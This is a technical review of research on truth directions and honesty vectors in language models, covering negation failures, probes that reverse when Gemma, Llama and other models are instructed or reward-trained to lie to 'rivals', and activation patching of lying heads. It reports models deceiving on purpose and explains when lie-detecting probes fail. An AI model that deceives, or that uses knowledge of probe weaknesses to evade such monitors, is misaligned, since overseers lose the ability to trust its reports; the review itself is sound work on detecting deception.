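Linear artificial tomography can also produce a truth direction. Zou and colleagues use the version of the procedure for concepts. With "truthfulness" as the concept, their general template becomes "Consider the amount of truthfulness in the following:", then the text, then "The amount of truthfulness is". They record the activation at the last token, just before the model would answer. The prompt asks about truthfulness because a model shown true and false text won't necessarily represent truth prominently.

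Zou and colleagues then subtract the activations of different texts from one another and take the first principal component of the differences. If the pairs are random, some differences run from false to true and others from true to false, so truth tends to cancel out of their average, and the sign-flipping used in the honesty version is unnecessary. Labels are needed only to choose the layer and the sign. In one version, they built the direction from 50 questions from ARC, a set of school science questions, and used 25 more to choose the layer and sign. In another, they used five examples that Llama-2-Chat-13B had written, plus five more for choosing the layer and sign. Averaged over three model sizes, the directions from ARC scored 56.8% on TruthfulQA, and those from the model-written examples scored 60.6%.

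PCA could still return a direction for some other property that varies more than truth does. Asking about truthfulness makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

Representation engineering produces both honesty vectors and truth directions. We can infer little about what a vector measures from the method that produced it, such as LAT or a probe, unless we also know whether the instruction or the text varied.

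### Why "not" breaks a truth direction

A direction trained on affirmative statements could track whether the names in a statement often appear together, instead of whether the statement is true. "Paris is in France" is true and pairs two names that often appear together. "Paris is not in France" pairs the same names but is false, so such a direction would get negated statements backwards. Marks and Tegmark found a similar reversal in the probabilities LLaMA-2-70B assigns to statements about cities. The correlation between a statement's truth and its log probability was 0.85 for affirmative statements and −0.63 for negated ones.

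Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) showed in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* that this is a practical problem. They tested CCS and Azaria and Mitchell's classifier, a small neural network trained on affirmative statements. The model was LLaMA 30b, according to *Still no lie detector for LLMs*, a shorter online version. They concluded that both methods fail to generalise in very basic ways. For example, Azaria and Mitchell's classifier did not generalise to statements containing "not". They inferred that it had learned a feature that correlates with truth in its training data but not elsewhere.

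Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explain the failure with two directions. They approximate the activation of statement j in dataset i as

âᵢⱼ = μᵢ + τᵢⱼ t_G + τᵢⱼ pᵢ t_P

Here μᵢ is the average activation of dataset i, which might contain negated statements about cities. The label τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, while p is 1 for an affirmative dataset and −1 for a negated one. The general truth direction, t_G, points from false to true for both affirmative and negated statements. The polarity-sensitive direction, t_P, points from false to true for affirmative statements but from true to false for negated ones. Bürger and colleagues choose t_G and t_P to minimize the squared distance between the formula's output and the real activations.

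Suppose t_G = (1, 0) and t_P = (0, 1). If we train only on affirmative statements, the difference of means points along t_G + t_P, or (1, 1). The last column of this table gives each statement's score along that direction.

| Statement | True? | Activation minus average | Score along (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | Yes | (1, 1) | 2 |
| Paris is in Italy | No | (−1, −1) | −2 |
| Paris is not in Italy | Yes | (1, −1) | 0 |
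| Paris is not in France | No | (−1, 1) | 0 |

The direction separates the affirmative statements perfectly but does not separate the negated ones. More generally, the gap between true and false negated statements along this direction is 2(|t_G|² − |t_P|²). If t_P is longer than t_G, the gap is negative, so false negated statements score higher than true ones.

Training on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements is a simple repair. The difference of means is 2(t_G + t_P) for affirmative statements and 2(t_G − t_P) for negated ones, so t_P cancels in balanced data and only t_G remains. Ordinary mass-mean probing on such data should therefore do nearly as well as a more elaborate method. Bürger and colleagues tested probes in LLaMA3-8B on topics left out of training. Mass-mean probing scored 92.2%, compared with 94.6% for logistic regression, 93.9% for their own method, and 84.8%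 for CCS.

Their method, TTPD (Training of Truth and Polarity Direction), scores each activation along t_G and along a separate direction that indicates whether the statement is negated, then trains a logistic regression on those two scores. It uses the second score because affirmative and negated statements need slightly different thresholds.

TTPD's advantage was clearer on replies that the model wrote in role-play, for instance as an estate agent with a reason to hide termites. It correctly classified 93.8% of them, compared with 90.5% for mass-mean probing and 79% for logistic regression, even though all the probes were trained only on simple factual statements. However, the test covered just 49 lies and 55 truthful replies, because Bürger and colleagues left out the ambiguous ones of the model's 208 replies, which a lie detector in use would also have to handle.

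Bürger and colleagues found the same two-dimensional pattern in Gemma, Llama and Mistral models, and t_G also worked on German statements and on sentences joined by "and" or "or". They claim only that truth takes up at least two dimensions. They could still separate true from false statements about cities after removing both directions, probably because of features that match truth only within that topic. This is a good reason to train on several topics, with an equal number of statements from each.

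### Which models have a consistent truth direction

*Truth is Universal* attributes the failure on negation to the choice of training statements. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* argues that the failure also depends on the model. The researchers trained four kinds of probe on affirmative statements about a topic and tested them on the negations of those statements. They counted a topic as a success if the AUROC was above 0.5.

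| Model | Topics on which probes passed, out of six |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B and its chat version | 0 |
| Llama-2-13B and its chat version | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B and its instruct version | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 6 |

From Llama-2-13B-Chat upwards, the choice of probe made little difference. They conclude that a consistent truth direction appears only in more capable models, and that simple probes can find it when it is there. To check that the direction wasn't an artifact of the probes, they also trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B with random weights. The AUROCs on a held-out set were between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 for the trained model.

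The trend is plausible, but an AUROC above 0.5 is a very weak criterion. By Bürger and colleagues' formula, a difference-of-means probe should pass whenever t_G is even slightly longer than t_P. A pass therefore doesn't mean that t_P has disappeared, and a probe could pass on all six topics and still make too many mistakes on negated statements to be useful.

The results may also depend on the layer, since the researchers used only one for each model. Marks and Tegmark found that the directions for affirmative and negated statements about cities were opposite in the early layers of LLaMA-2-13B, became perpendicular, and aligned only in later layers. A model that fails at layer 12 might therefore pass at a later one. Including negated statements in the training data takes little extra work, so it makes sense for models of any size.

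### Does a better probe mean a dishonest model?

Li and colleagues report that their probe was 40 percentage points more accurate at classifying answers than LLaMA-7B was at answering the same questions. They say the model "knows" the right answer in a certain sense but doesn't give it. Zou and colleagues found a similar gap and drew the stronger conclusion that models are often dishonest.

The 40-point gap is between scores on two different tasks. The probe only has to classify a finished answer as true or false, so guessing would be right about half the time. The model has to write an answer to a question that was chosen because many people get it wrong. The gap could therefore arise without dishonesty, as when a student recognises the right answer in a multiple-choice exam but couldn't have written it. The size of the gap also depends on the measure. In their main table, Li and colleagues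 report that 31.6% of LLaMA-7B's answers are truthful, which would make the gap about 52 points.

Zou and colleagues' comparison is fairer in one respect, because the model and the direction choose from the same options. But the standard score depends on which option the model assigns the highest probability, and a misconception can be probable simply because people repeat it. Asking the model to rate each option's truthfulness in words closed very little of the gap between the standard score and the direction's score at 7 billion parameters, nearly all of it at 13 billion, and most of it at 70 billion. At 13 billion, the standard score was 35.9%, the verbal ratings scored 50.3%, and the truthfulness directions scored between 49.6% and 54.2%.

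Zou and colleagues also suggest that larger models may be less honest, because the verbal ratings improved with size while the standard score did not. The same figures also fit a more ordinary explanation, that larger models are better at judging whether a statement is true but no better at avoiding popular misconceptions when they predict text.

Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, looked at individual questions to see what such disagreements consist of. They compared a linear probe with the model's own answers, which they call queries, on three datasets and two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J. They distinguish three situations in which probes can do better:

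- In *confabulation*, the query is confidently wrong and the probe is unsure.
- In *heterogeneity*, the probe and the query are each better on different questions.
- In what they call "deception", in quotation marks, the probe is confidently right and the query is confidently wrong.

Only the last of these resembles a model that knows the truth and says something else, and it was rare on two of the three datasets. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions from web searches, the probes were about one point more accurate than the models' own answers. On SciQ, a set of science exam questions, they were ahead by 2.7 points in GPT2-XL and 4.5 in GPT-J. A weighted average of the two sets of predictions raised GPT-J's accuracy on SciQ from 88.6% for the probe alone to 90.5%. Adding the model's own answers would have helped little if the probe had simply revealed what the model believed.

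The exception was CREAK, a set of true and false claims written by crowdworkers. Here the probes scored 12 and 21 points higher than the queries, and confident contradictions were more common. But the queries scored only 51.1% and 50.4%, barely better than guessing. Liu and colleagues used one prompt format for each experiment and think a better one would probably change the CREAK results substantially. They add that even a confident contradiction is not enough to show that a model believes one thing and chooses to say another.

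Training also explains part of the probes' advantage. A probe learns from thousands of labelled examples, while the model answers without any. When Liu and colleagues gave GPT2-XL comparable training by fine-tuning it on correct answers, its own answers beat the probe by 6.9 points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK, but trailed it by 1.7 on BoolQ. Both of these models are far weaker than current ones, so the proportions may have changed, but comparing a trained probe with the answers of a model that hasn't been fine-tuned on the task would be just as unfair today.

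A fairer test compares the probe with the model's own judgement of the same statements. In a 2025 study of lie detection, Anthropic asked models to classify their own statements as truthful or not, including lies that they had been fine-tuned to tell. This gave an average AUROC of 0.82. The best method in the study, which also relied on asking a model, but one fine-tuned for honesty, reached 0.88. If a probe is more accurate than a model's first answer but no more accurate than the model's considered judgement of that answer, it hasn't found anything that the model wouldn't reveal when asked.

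Burns and colleagues found better evidence of a real difference between a model's internal representations and its output when they placed several wrongly answered questions before the one they wanted answered. Most of the models were largely unaffected by these misleading prompts, but the accuracy of UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The accuracy of CCS, using the same model's activations, went from 82.1% to 83.8%, so the activations still contained the information when the answers got worse. Because the model and the task stayed the same, neither a difference in difficulty nor the probe's extra training can easily explain the change. Still, the model was most likely continuing the pattern of wrong answers in its prompt, which doesn't require any intention to deceive.

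## What each training contrast can separate

The usual honesty vector is computed from true statements only, and the usual truth direction is computed from prompts that don't ask the model to lie. Both methods therefore omit some combinations of statement and instruction. Simple algebra shows what including those combinations would cancel.

### A model with three vectors

The following model is an illustration, not a published result. Suppose that the activation for a statement is

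a = m + T·t + S·s + T·S·c

T is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and S is +1 for an honest stance and −1 for a lying one. The vector m is the average activation, and t, s and c are perpendicular vectors for truth, stance and compliance. T·S is +1 when the statement fits the stance, meaning an honest speaker makes a true statement or a liar makes a false one.

Bürger and colleagues used a very similar formula for affirmative and negated statements. Jayabahu notes the parallel, in which the speaker's role replaces the word "not".

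To build an honesty vector from true statements, we set T to 1 and subtract the lying run from the honest one:

(m + t + s + c) − (m + t − s − c) = 2(s + c)

Truth cancels, but compliance doesn't. With false statements the difference is 2(s − c), so averaging over equal numbers of true and false statements leaves 2s. The same subtraction gives the other designs:

| Comparison | Difference of averages |
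|---|---|
| Honest minus lying, true statements only | 2(s + c) |
| Honest minus lying, true and false statements equally | 2s |
| True minus false, honest contexts only | 2(t + c) |
| True minus false, honest and lying contexts equally | 2t |
| The model's own honest answers minus its own lies | 2(t + s) |

The last row assumes that the model knows the facts and follows its instructions. Its honest answers are then true and its lies false, so both kinds of answer comply and c cancels. But truth and stance always change together, so no amount of this data can separate them.

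Researchers can also label examples by the prescribed answer, as *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* does. Over balanced data, this contrast isolates 2c, but within a single instruction the label is just the truth label or its reverse.

 
*When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) fits its probes separately for each instruction, so its design is of the latter kind.

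### How compliance makes the two directions alike

Suppose that s, t and c are perpendicular to one another, and that s has length 3 and t has length 2. If c has length 3, the cosine between the honesty vector s + c and the truth direction t + c is 9/(√18 × √13), or about 0.59. If c has length 1, the cosine is only 0.14. In both cases, the similarity comes entirely from the compliance signal c, which both vectors include, so it isn't evidence that honesty and truth are related inside the model.

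The table below gives the score of each kind of statement along the two directions, leaving out m.

| Statement and stance | t + c, when c = 3 | t + c, when c = 1 | s + c, when c = 3 | s + c, when c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, honest | 13 | 5 | 18 | 10 |
| False, honest | −13 | −5 | 0 | 8 |
| True, lying | −5 | 3 | −18 | −10 |
| False, lying | 5 | −3 | 0 | −8 |

When t has length 2 and c has length 3, the truth direction works perfectly in honest contexts but ranks a liar's false statements above the true ones. The gap between the liar's true and false statements is 2(4 − 9) = −10. When c has length 1, the gap is 2(4 − 1) = +6, so the ranking is correct. In general, the ranking of a liar's statements reverses when c is longer than t.

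When c is 3, the honesty vector doesn't separate an honest speaker's mistake from a liar's lie, because both score 0.

A common test compares the model's own honest answers (the top row) with its own lies (the bottom row), and it would miss both problems. On this comparison, the truth direction gives a gap of 8 and the honesty vector a gap of 18, whatever the length of c. A detector could therefore have a high AUROC even if it ranks a liar's statements backwards or its threshold fails. With c at 3, the midpoint between true and false statements in honest contexts is 0, but the liar's false statements score 5, so a threshold at that midpoint would label them true.

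The length of c depends on what the model computes. The product T·S is an exclusive-or (XOR), which records whether two labels match. The forum discussion *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* covers experiments where linear probes could detect XORs with no obvious use, such as the XOR of whether the word "true" is present and whether "banana" is. One commenter argued that basic features should be more prominent in the activations than XORs derived from them, but said an XOR might count as basic if the model used it. Compliance seems a good candidate for such an XOR, because a model that lies on instruction has to combine the truth with the instruction to work out what to say. So c could well be long, especially close to the point where the model answers.

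### What the model leaves out

T and S each take two values, so there are four average activations, and some choice of m, t, s and c always reproduces all four exactly. The formula is much less reliable for individual statements, because it adds the same vectors every time, while the effects in a real network may be nonlinear. For instance, an instruction to lie might change the activations a lot for a famous fact and hardly at all for an obscure one.

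The formula also leaves out most of what an activation contains. After Bürger and colleagues averaged out differences unrelated to truth, two principal components explained more than 60% of the remaining variance, but they explained only about 10% of the variance in the raw activations.

Labelling true statements +1 and false statements −1 puts them at opposite ends of one line. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad found that, on average across 16 models, the directions for "is true" and "is false" were not exact opposites. The better their probe generalised, the less opposed the two directions were.

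The vectors t and s may also not be perpendicular. The subtractions in the first table still work in that case, but the score along one vector also depends on the other. If t and s have a cosine of 0.5, a balanced design still recovers s, but true statements score 6 points higher than false ones along s, compared with an 18-point difference between honest and lying stances. A score difference between true and false statements is therefore not enough to show that the experimenter used the wrong training data.

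Default honesty is harder to deal with. As von Klinski and colleagues note, developers train chat models to be honest, so a false statement can violate that training even when it follows the current instruction. A signal for "this is what the assistant would normally say" would have the same sign as T in all four combinations, at least for facts the model knows, so balancing the stances can't remove it from t. Because of this training, a prompt with no instruction is also probably closer to an honest context than to a neutral one, so a truth direction from plain statements may contain a good deal of c.

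### A game with allies and rivals

Jayabahu tested whether a truth probe fitted only in honest contexts would reverse when the model lies. The test used the game described earlier, in which the model should tell an ally the secret bit and a rival the opposite. The letter code changes on every trial, so the prescribed letter is almost uncorrelated with the prescribed answer.

T is now the bit, S is the speaker's role and T·S is the prescribed answer. Jayabahu trained logistic regressions to predict the bit from the residual stream at the last token of the prompt, just before the model answers. The *ally-fit* probe, trained on ally trials alone, corresponds to t + c, and the *mixed-fit* probe, trained on ally and rival trials together, corresponds to t. Jayabahu tested both on how well they rank the bit on held-out rival trials.

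On ally trials the bit and the prescribed answer are the same, so training a probe to predict either one produces the same probe and the same scores. On rival trials the two labels are opposites. Suppose the probe ranks a rival trial with bit 1 above one with bit 0 in only 3 of every 100 pairs. As a truth probe, its AUROC is 0.03. Scoring it against the prescribed answer reverses every pair, so the AUROC becomes 0.97. The two scores add up to one for any model because the labels are opposites.

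We should expect a good detector of the prescribed answer to score near zero, so that score does not by itself show that the model has hidden the truth or stopped representing it.

### The probes that reversed and the ones that didn't

The main experiment trained Gemma-2-9B with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn more reward. The model earned 1 point for telling an ally the truth and 1.5 for deceiving a rival, and lost points for deceiving an ally or telling a rival the truth. After training, it gave every rival in the evaluation a false answer. Jayabahu repeated the training three times. At the final layer, the ally-fit probe had a mean AUROC of 0.006 on rival trials, while the mixed-fit probe scored 1.000 every time.

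The speaker's role is the same on all rival trials, so a probe that detected only the role couldn't have reached 1.000. The mixed-fit probe must have used information about the bit.

Other models and training settings gave these final-layer results:

| Model | Source of the lying | False answers to rivals | Ally-fit AUROC | Mixed-fit AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, three runs | Reward | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
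| Llama-3.1-8B, larger steps and batches | Reward | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, revised rewards | Reward | 99.6% | 0.023 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Instruction | 93.7% | 0.019 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Instruction | 79.7% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B | Reward | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, original settings | Reward | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |

The reversal depends on the layer. In one of the Gemma runs, the ally-fit probe still ranked the rival trials reliably at layer 16, but its score fell to 0.354 at layer 26 and was 0.000 from layer 29 to layer 42, the last. The mixed-fit probe reached 1.000 by layer 4 and stayed there. In the three-vector model, this would mean that c becomes larger than t partway through the network, as the language model prepares its answer.

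The Mistral model and the second Llama model learned to tell allies the truth and to give every rival the same answer, whatever the bit was. Since the bit was 0 about half the time, about half of their answers to rivals were false, which makes it look as if they had learned to lie only some of the time.

This may explain why their ally-fit probes didn't reverse. If the probe partly tracks the answer the model is about to give, instead of the one the game prescribes, that answer can't affect the ranking of these models' rival trials because it is the same on all of them. The ranking then depends on the true bit. In the models that always lied to rivals, the given and prescribed answers match. Jayabahu doesn't report how the same probe scores against each answer on trials where a model makes mistakes, which could show which one it tracks.

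The three-vector model doesn't predict these exceptions. It implies that if the ally-fit and mixed-fit directions have a cosine of 0.56, c is about 1.5 times as long as t and the ally-fit probe should reverse. Jayabahu measured that cosine at the final layer of a reward-trained Llama model that gave rivals a constant answer, but the probe didn't reverse. Part of the mismatch could come from logistic regression, whose weights also depend on noise in the activations. The three-vector model is better for explaining why reversal is possible than for predicting when it will happen.

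The rate of lying doesn't predict it either. In a version of the game without the letter code, an instructed Mistral model lied to every rival, yet its ally-fit probe scored 0.970. That model told allies the truth only 53% of the time, so it wasn't really adapting its answer to the speaker. In every recorded run where the model answered allies truthfully at least 98% of the time and rivals falsely at least 99% of the time, the final-layer score was 0.056 or lower. Reliable switching between truth and lies seems to be a warning sign of reversal, though the instructed Gemma model in the table reversed with much less reliable lying.

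### Refitting can create a difference between conditions

Researchers often train a new probe for each prompt or model and compare the results. Jayabahu tried this on Llama-3.1-8B with fixed weights and 15 wordings of the instruction to deceive rivals. The model answered with the digit itself. For 14 of the wordings, new probes fit on ally trials had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000 on rival trials, which would suggest that some wordings reverse the model's representation of truth.

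Scores from a single *frozen* probe, fitted on the remaining wording, ranged only from 0.875 to 1.000 across the same 14 conditions. On the rival trials for one wording, the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen probe scored 0.986, even though both had classified every held-out ally trial correctly.

The three-vector model shows how this can happen. On ally trials, t and c each separate the two bits perfectly on their own, so a small change in the training data could shift logistic regression towards either one without changing its accuracy on allies. Two wordings with nearly identical rates of lying (80.3% and 80.5%) produced refitted probes with AUROCs of 0.998 and 0.080, so how often the model lied can't explain the difference.

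A frozen probe tests whether an existing direction still works on a new task, while a refitted probe tests whether the information can still be found, so a frozen probe isn't always the better measurement. Jayabahu also applied mixed-fit probes from the original game, without refitting, to a task where the model had to work out the bit. On the reward-trained Gemma model, their AUROC fell as low as 0.282, while probes refitted on the new task reached 1.000.

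### Instruction pairs in the same game

The honesty-vector recipe has a similar ambiguity when the model writes its own answers. The label records whether the experimenter told the model to lie, but a lie detector needs to know whether it did. On trials where the deceptive instruction calls for a lie, and with equal numbers of each instruction, Jayabahu shows that the two labels agree at the rate

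γ = ½[(1 − d_honest) + d_deceptive]

where each d is the rate at which the model lies under that instruction. If the model always obeys, γ is 1 and the labels are identical. Llama-3.1-8B lied on 11.8% of these trials under the honest instruction and 68.8% under the deceptive one, so the labels agreed 78.5% of the time.

Trials where the two labels disagree can show which label a probe's output matches. A model that almost always follows instructions is a poor subject for this test, because getting an expected 25 or more disagreements takes about 100 trials when γ is 0.75, but 2,500 when it is 0.99.

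Jayabahu trained probes on Gemma-2-9B to recognise the deceptive instruction, then checked whether they scored lies higher than disobedient true answers, using only rival trials with that instruction. Each probe was trained on four instruction wordings and tested on the fifth. Only two of the five wordings had enough lies and enough disobedient true answers to compare. At the final layer, the AUROC was 0.607 for one and 0.080 for the other. Two wordings are a small sample, but a probe that tends to score lies higher under one wording and lower under another doesn't reliably measure whether the model lied.

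### How far the result reaches

The prompt states the secret bit, so a mixed-fit probe might just be reading a copy of it. Jayabahu addressed this with prompts that instead give two quantities and a rule for comparing them, such as setting the bit to 1 if one queue is shorter than another. The rule changes direction between trials, so the model has to combine it with the quantities to get the bit.

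On an instructed Gemma model, the mixed-fit probe did no better than chance up to layer 16 and reached 1.000 by layer 24. A bit stated in the prompt was readable by layer 4, so the delay is good evidence that the probe wasn't reading a copied token. But this model lied on only 54.5% of rival trials and answered 73.3% of ally trials correctly. Three attempts failed to train a model by reward to lie selectively about an inferred bit. The near-zero score on a thoroughly deceptive model therefore comes only from the version with the bit stated in the prompt.

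The mixed-fit probe also had about twice as much training data (700 trials versus roughly 350), and Jayabahu ran no comparison with equal amounts. The amount alone seems unlikely to explain a change from 0.006 to 1.000, because additional ally trials would still have identical labels for truth and the prescribed answer. A more reasonable concern is that the extra trials were labelled examples of the behaviour being tested, which someone monitoring a model that hasn't yet been caught lying won't have.

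Being able to decode the bit doesn't show that the model uses it. Adding the mixed-fit direction to the reward-trained Gemma model's activations made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful at the layers and strengths tested. The game's answers are also only one character long, and Jayabahu did not test whether the same fitting method helps with lies in longer text.

### Fitting on all four combinations

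These results recommend crossing truth with stance, which means collecting true and false statements under both honest and lying instructions. If A and B are the average activations for true and false statements under the honest instruction, and C and D are the averages for true and false statements under the lying one, then

t = ¼(A − B + C − D)

s = ¼(A + B − C − D)

c = ¼(A − B − C + D)

One dataset thus gives a truth direction, an honesty vector and a compliance vector. Measuring the compliance vector c directly also shows how much compliance could have affected a direction computed from a narrower dataset.

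When the truth direction is computed as a difference of averages, it depends on the share q of examples with the honest instruction and equals 2(t + (2q − 1)c). With t at 2 and c at 3, the direction still reverses on liars if three quarters of the examples are honest, but not if two thirds are. Logistic regression should depend less on the exact proportions if it has enough examples of each combination.

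Von Klinski and colleagues used a similar design on Llama 3.3 70B. Their training data combined true and false statements, both affirmative and negated, with yes-or-no questions that came with an instruction to give the factually wrong answer. They supplied both answers to each question and labelled each answer by whether it was factually correct. In these questions, which made up a third of the training data, the correct answer was therefore the one that disobeyed the instruction. The instruction clearly took effect, since the model assigned the wrong answer more than 99% of the two options' combined probability.

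To test for compliance, they asked simple questions with a formatting rule, such as putting the answer in square brackets. For "What is 7+6?", the correct answer "(13)" breaks the rule and the wrong answer "[11]" follows it. Their probe ranked correct answers above wrong ones with an AUROC of 1.000. Two truth probes without the added questions scored 0.070 and 0.105. A rebuilt version of Zou and colleagues' honesty vector scored 0.069. Its training left out the last five tokens of each statement, but that doesn't seem to remove the compliance signal.

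The three-vector model would predict the honesty vector's failure. A vector built from true statements contains s and c but no t, so it should rank the answers backwards when the stance is constant and truth opposes compliance. But obeying a formatting rule isn't the same as saying what a liar should say, so the failure is only suggestive evidence for the model. Von Klinski and colleagues say their own perfect score is not very surprising, since they designed the training data to separate truth from compliance. The more informative result is that training on instructions to answer wrongly carried over to a rule about brackets.

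The output code should also change from trial to trial, as in the ally and rival game. Jayabahu warns that changing the code doesn't expose a model that gives everyone the same answer in different letters, and recommends reporting the rate of lying separately for each value of the truth.

The instructions used to build an honesty vector need similar variation in wording. In the tests on Gemma-2-9B, probes at layers 24 and 32 detected the deceptive instruction in every wording left out of training, with AUROCs of at least 0.974. At layer 8, the AUROC was 0.404 for the one wording that contained no vocabulary about truth, correctness or disclosure. An early-layer honesty vector may therefore depend on particular words even when it performs well on most prompts.

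Before comparing prompts, models or stages of training, the experimenter should choose the layer and freeze the probe, then score every condition with it. The scores of a refitted probe are also worth reporting. If the frozen probe's score drops and the refitted probe's stays high, the information is still linearly recoverable, but the old direction no longer measures it correctly. If only the refitted probe's score drops, as with the wording that scored 0.080 refitted and 0.986 frozen, the new fit is the more likely cause.

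## Testing the directions on instructed liars and simulated speakers

We can learn what the honesty vector and the truth direction track by freezing both and testing each on the kind of data used to find the other. We use the honesty vector to score true and false statements under a neutral prompt, and the truth direction to score statements while the model is lying.

### How to read the two-way test

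An honesty vector that scores true statements higher under a neutral prompt might be tracking either truth or compliance, since a chat model probably treats a neutral prompt much like an instruction to be honest. Repeating the test under an instruction to lie distinguishes the two, as in the "lie" rows of the Paris table. To check for stance, we compare the scores of the same statements under honest and lying instructions.

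This table gives the AUROC that each pure signal would produce with equal numbers of true and false statements.

| The direction tracks | True above false, neutral prompt | True above false, told to lie | Honest above lying, same statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Stance | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Compliance | Up to 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

Scores are harder to interpret when a vector mixes components. In the three-vector model, an honesty vector built from true statements contains both stance and compliance. If the two are equally strong, the vector would score up to 1 in the first column, 0 in the second and 0.875 in the third. Someone who ran only the first and third tests could conclude that the vector detects both truth and candour.

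Most of the experiments below test truth directions on a liar or a character with false opinions. None tests an honesty vector on plain statements. The closest is the formatting-rule test by von Klinski and colleagues, in which the honesty vector appeared to track compliance.

### Telling Llama-2 to lie

In *Localizing Lying in Llama*, Campbell, Ren and Guo (2023) asked Llama-2-70b-chat whether simple statements were true. They used only statements that the 7-billion-parameter version had classified correctly with a probability above 85%, so a wrong answer from the larger model was unlikely to result from a lack of knowledge.

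When told to lie, the model tended to write filler words before "True" but not before "False", which biased its first word towards "False". Campbell and colleagues fixed this by writing the start of its reply, for example "Oh that's an easy one! The statement is definitely". On scientific facts, the model then answered correctly 96.2% of the time when prompted to be honest and 4.4% when prompted to lie.

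One prompt asked the model to swap the words "True" and "False" but didn't mention lies or wrong answers. The model mostly ignored it and still got 81% to 91% of the facts right. If the model had obeyed, it would have given reversed answers without playing a liar, which would have helped to separate stance from the prescribed answer.

The researchers trained a probe on each attention head to predict whether the statement was true from the head's activations at the last token before the answer. They then tested the probes from the honest runs on the lying runs, and vice versa. In the early and middle layers, a fair number of probes transferred well, with accuracies up to 90%. After about layer 23 of 80, the accuracy of many probes fell as low as 10%, and the probes trained on honest runs pointed in nearly the opposite direction to those trained on lying runs.

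In the two-way test, the result suggests that probes in early layers track truth and probes in later layers track the prescribed answer. The later probes could also be tracking the word that the model is about to output. However, Campbell and colleagues found that attention layers before layer 40 contribute almost nothing directly to the choice between "True" and "False", and that most of the direct contribution comes from layers 45 to 75. The reversal starts about 20 layers earlier, so it more likely reflects preparation of the answer than the final step of outputting it.

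They also used activation patching to try to make the model answer honestly when told to lie. They ran it on the same statement with instructions to be honest and with instructions to lie, then copied activations from the honest run into the lying one. Copying the attention outputs of layers 19 to 23 at the last 25 tokens raised the lying run's accuracy from 2% to 63%. Copying only the outputs of the 46 heads in those layers that seemed to matter, 0.9% of the model's heads, raised it to 83%.

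Campbell and colleagues chose the heads using 50 scientific facts and one pair of prompts, but patching the same heads often worked with other prompts and topics. When the instruction was to answer "in a lying manner", patching restored accuracy to 98.1% on facts and 91.4% on chemical elements, where the honest model got 89.2%. With the original lying prompt, however, the patched model reached only 40.2% on statements about inventors, compared with 81.1% for the honest model.

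The number of patched tokens also mattered. Patching the 46 heads only at the last token, where the probes reversed, raised accuracy on facts from 4.4% to 8.8%, while patching them at the last 15 tokens raised it to 70.4%. The model's lie must therefore depend on activations at earlier tokens, and a probe at the last token may be detecting the result of a computation that happened mostly at those earlier tokens.

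Both runs used the same statement, so patching can't show whether the heads carry the honest stance, which the lying run then applies to the statement, or the correct answer itself. Campbell and colleagues leave open whether the reversal involves a "truth" bit, an "intent" bit or something else. We could learn more by copying the heads' activations from an honest run on "Paris is in Italy" into a lying run on "Paris is in France". The lying run should then answer "True" if the heads carry the stance and "False" if they carry the answer.

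### Does the truth survive the instruction to lie?

*When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* compares three prompts. The truthful prompt describes an honest assistant and asks it to assess a statement "correctly", the deceptive prompt describes a dishonest assistant and asks it to assess the statement "incorrectly", and the neutral prompt does neither. The table shows how often each model judged simple affirmative statements correctly.

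| Model | Truthful prompt | Deceptive prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.1% | 10.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 97.9% | 15.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 95.0% | 49.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 93.6% | 59.8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 99.5% | 60.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 97.1% | 78.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 96.1% | 92.2% |

Only the first two of these models clearly follow deceptive instructions, although the researchers say that all of them readily do. Mistral mostly did not follow the instruction. An accuracy near 50% could mean that a model lied about half the time or that it gave every statement the same answer, as some models did in the ally and rival game.

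The researchers examined the first two models more closely, using probes trained to predict the "True" or "False" that the instruction called for. The probes worked under all three prompts. The researchers infer from this that a single boundary in the middle layers predicts the answer under every prompt. They also infer that the model's factual signal remains, and that later layers produce the lie by changing the output word.

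The experiment doesn't support this inference. Each of the three prompts had its own probe, and therefore its own boundary, and the paper doesn't report testing one prompt's probe on another. Under the deceptive prompt, the instructed answer is the truth reversed, so a probe that predicts it shows that the activations still distinguish true statements from false ones. But any model that lies accurately would produce this result, even if its activations encoded only the lie it was about to tell.

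A better test would be to train the probe on runs with the truthful prompt and apply it unchanged to the deceptive runs. Campbell and colleagues' results on a different model suggest that the outcome would depend on the layer.

The second part of the study used sparse autoencoders, which represent an activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. For Llama, the dictionary had about 128,000 features per layer. The researchers averaged the features over a whole dataset under each prompt and compared the results. The averages changed sharply between the truthful and deceptive prompts around layers 10 to 15, but stayed close between the truthful and neutral prompts, with a cosine similarity above 0.95 throughout.

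The researchers interpret the change as a reorientation of the model's truth axis, but averages over a dataset are poor evidence for that. With equal numbers of true and false statements, the truth and compliance terms of the three-vector model cancel in the average, leaving only stance. The sharp change is therefore better evidence that, by those layers, the model represents the deceptive instruction. The prompt's wording could explain part of the change, although the words "honest" and "correctly" in the truthful prompt produced a much smaller one. The truthful and neutral prompts also gave similar results, which supports the assumption that a neutral prompt is nearly an honest one.

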